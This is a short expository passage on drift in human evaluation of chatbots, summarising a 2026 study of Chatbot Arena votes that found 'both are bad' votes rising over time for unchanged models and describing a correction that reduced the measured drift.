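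But that standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties did not change. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner also stayed flat. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

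Judges might therefore rate a response as bad in 2024 after accepting it in 2023, even though they would still rank it the same way against another response. Developers who collect absolute labels over a long period can correct for this drift by having judges repeatedly assess a fixed set of older responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it from each model's own, which cut the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.
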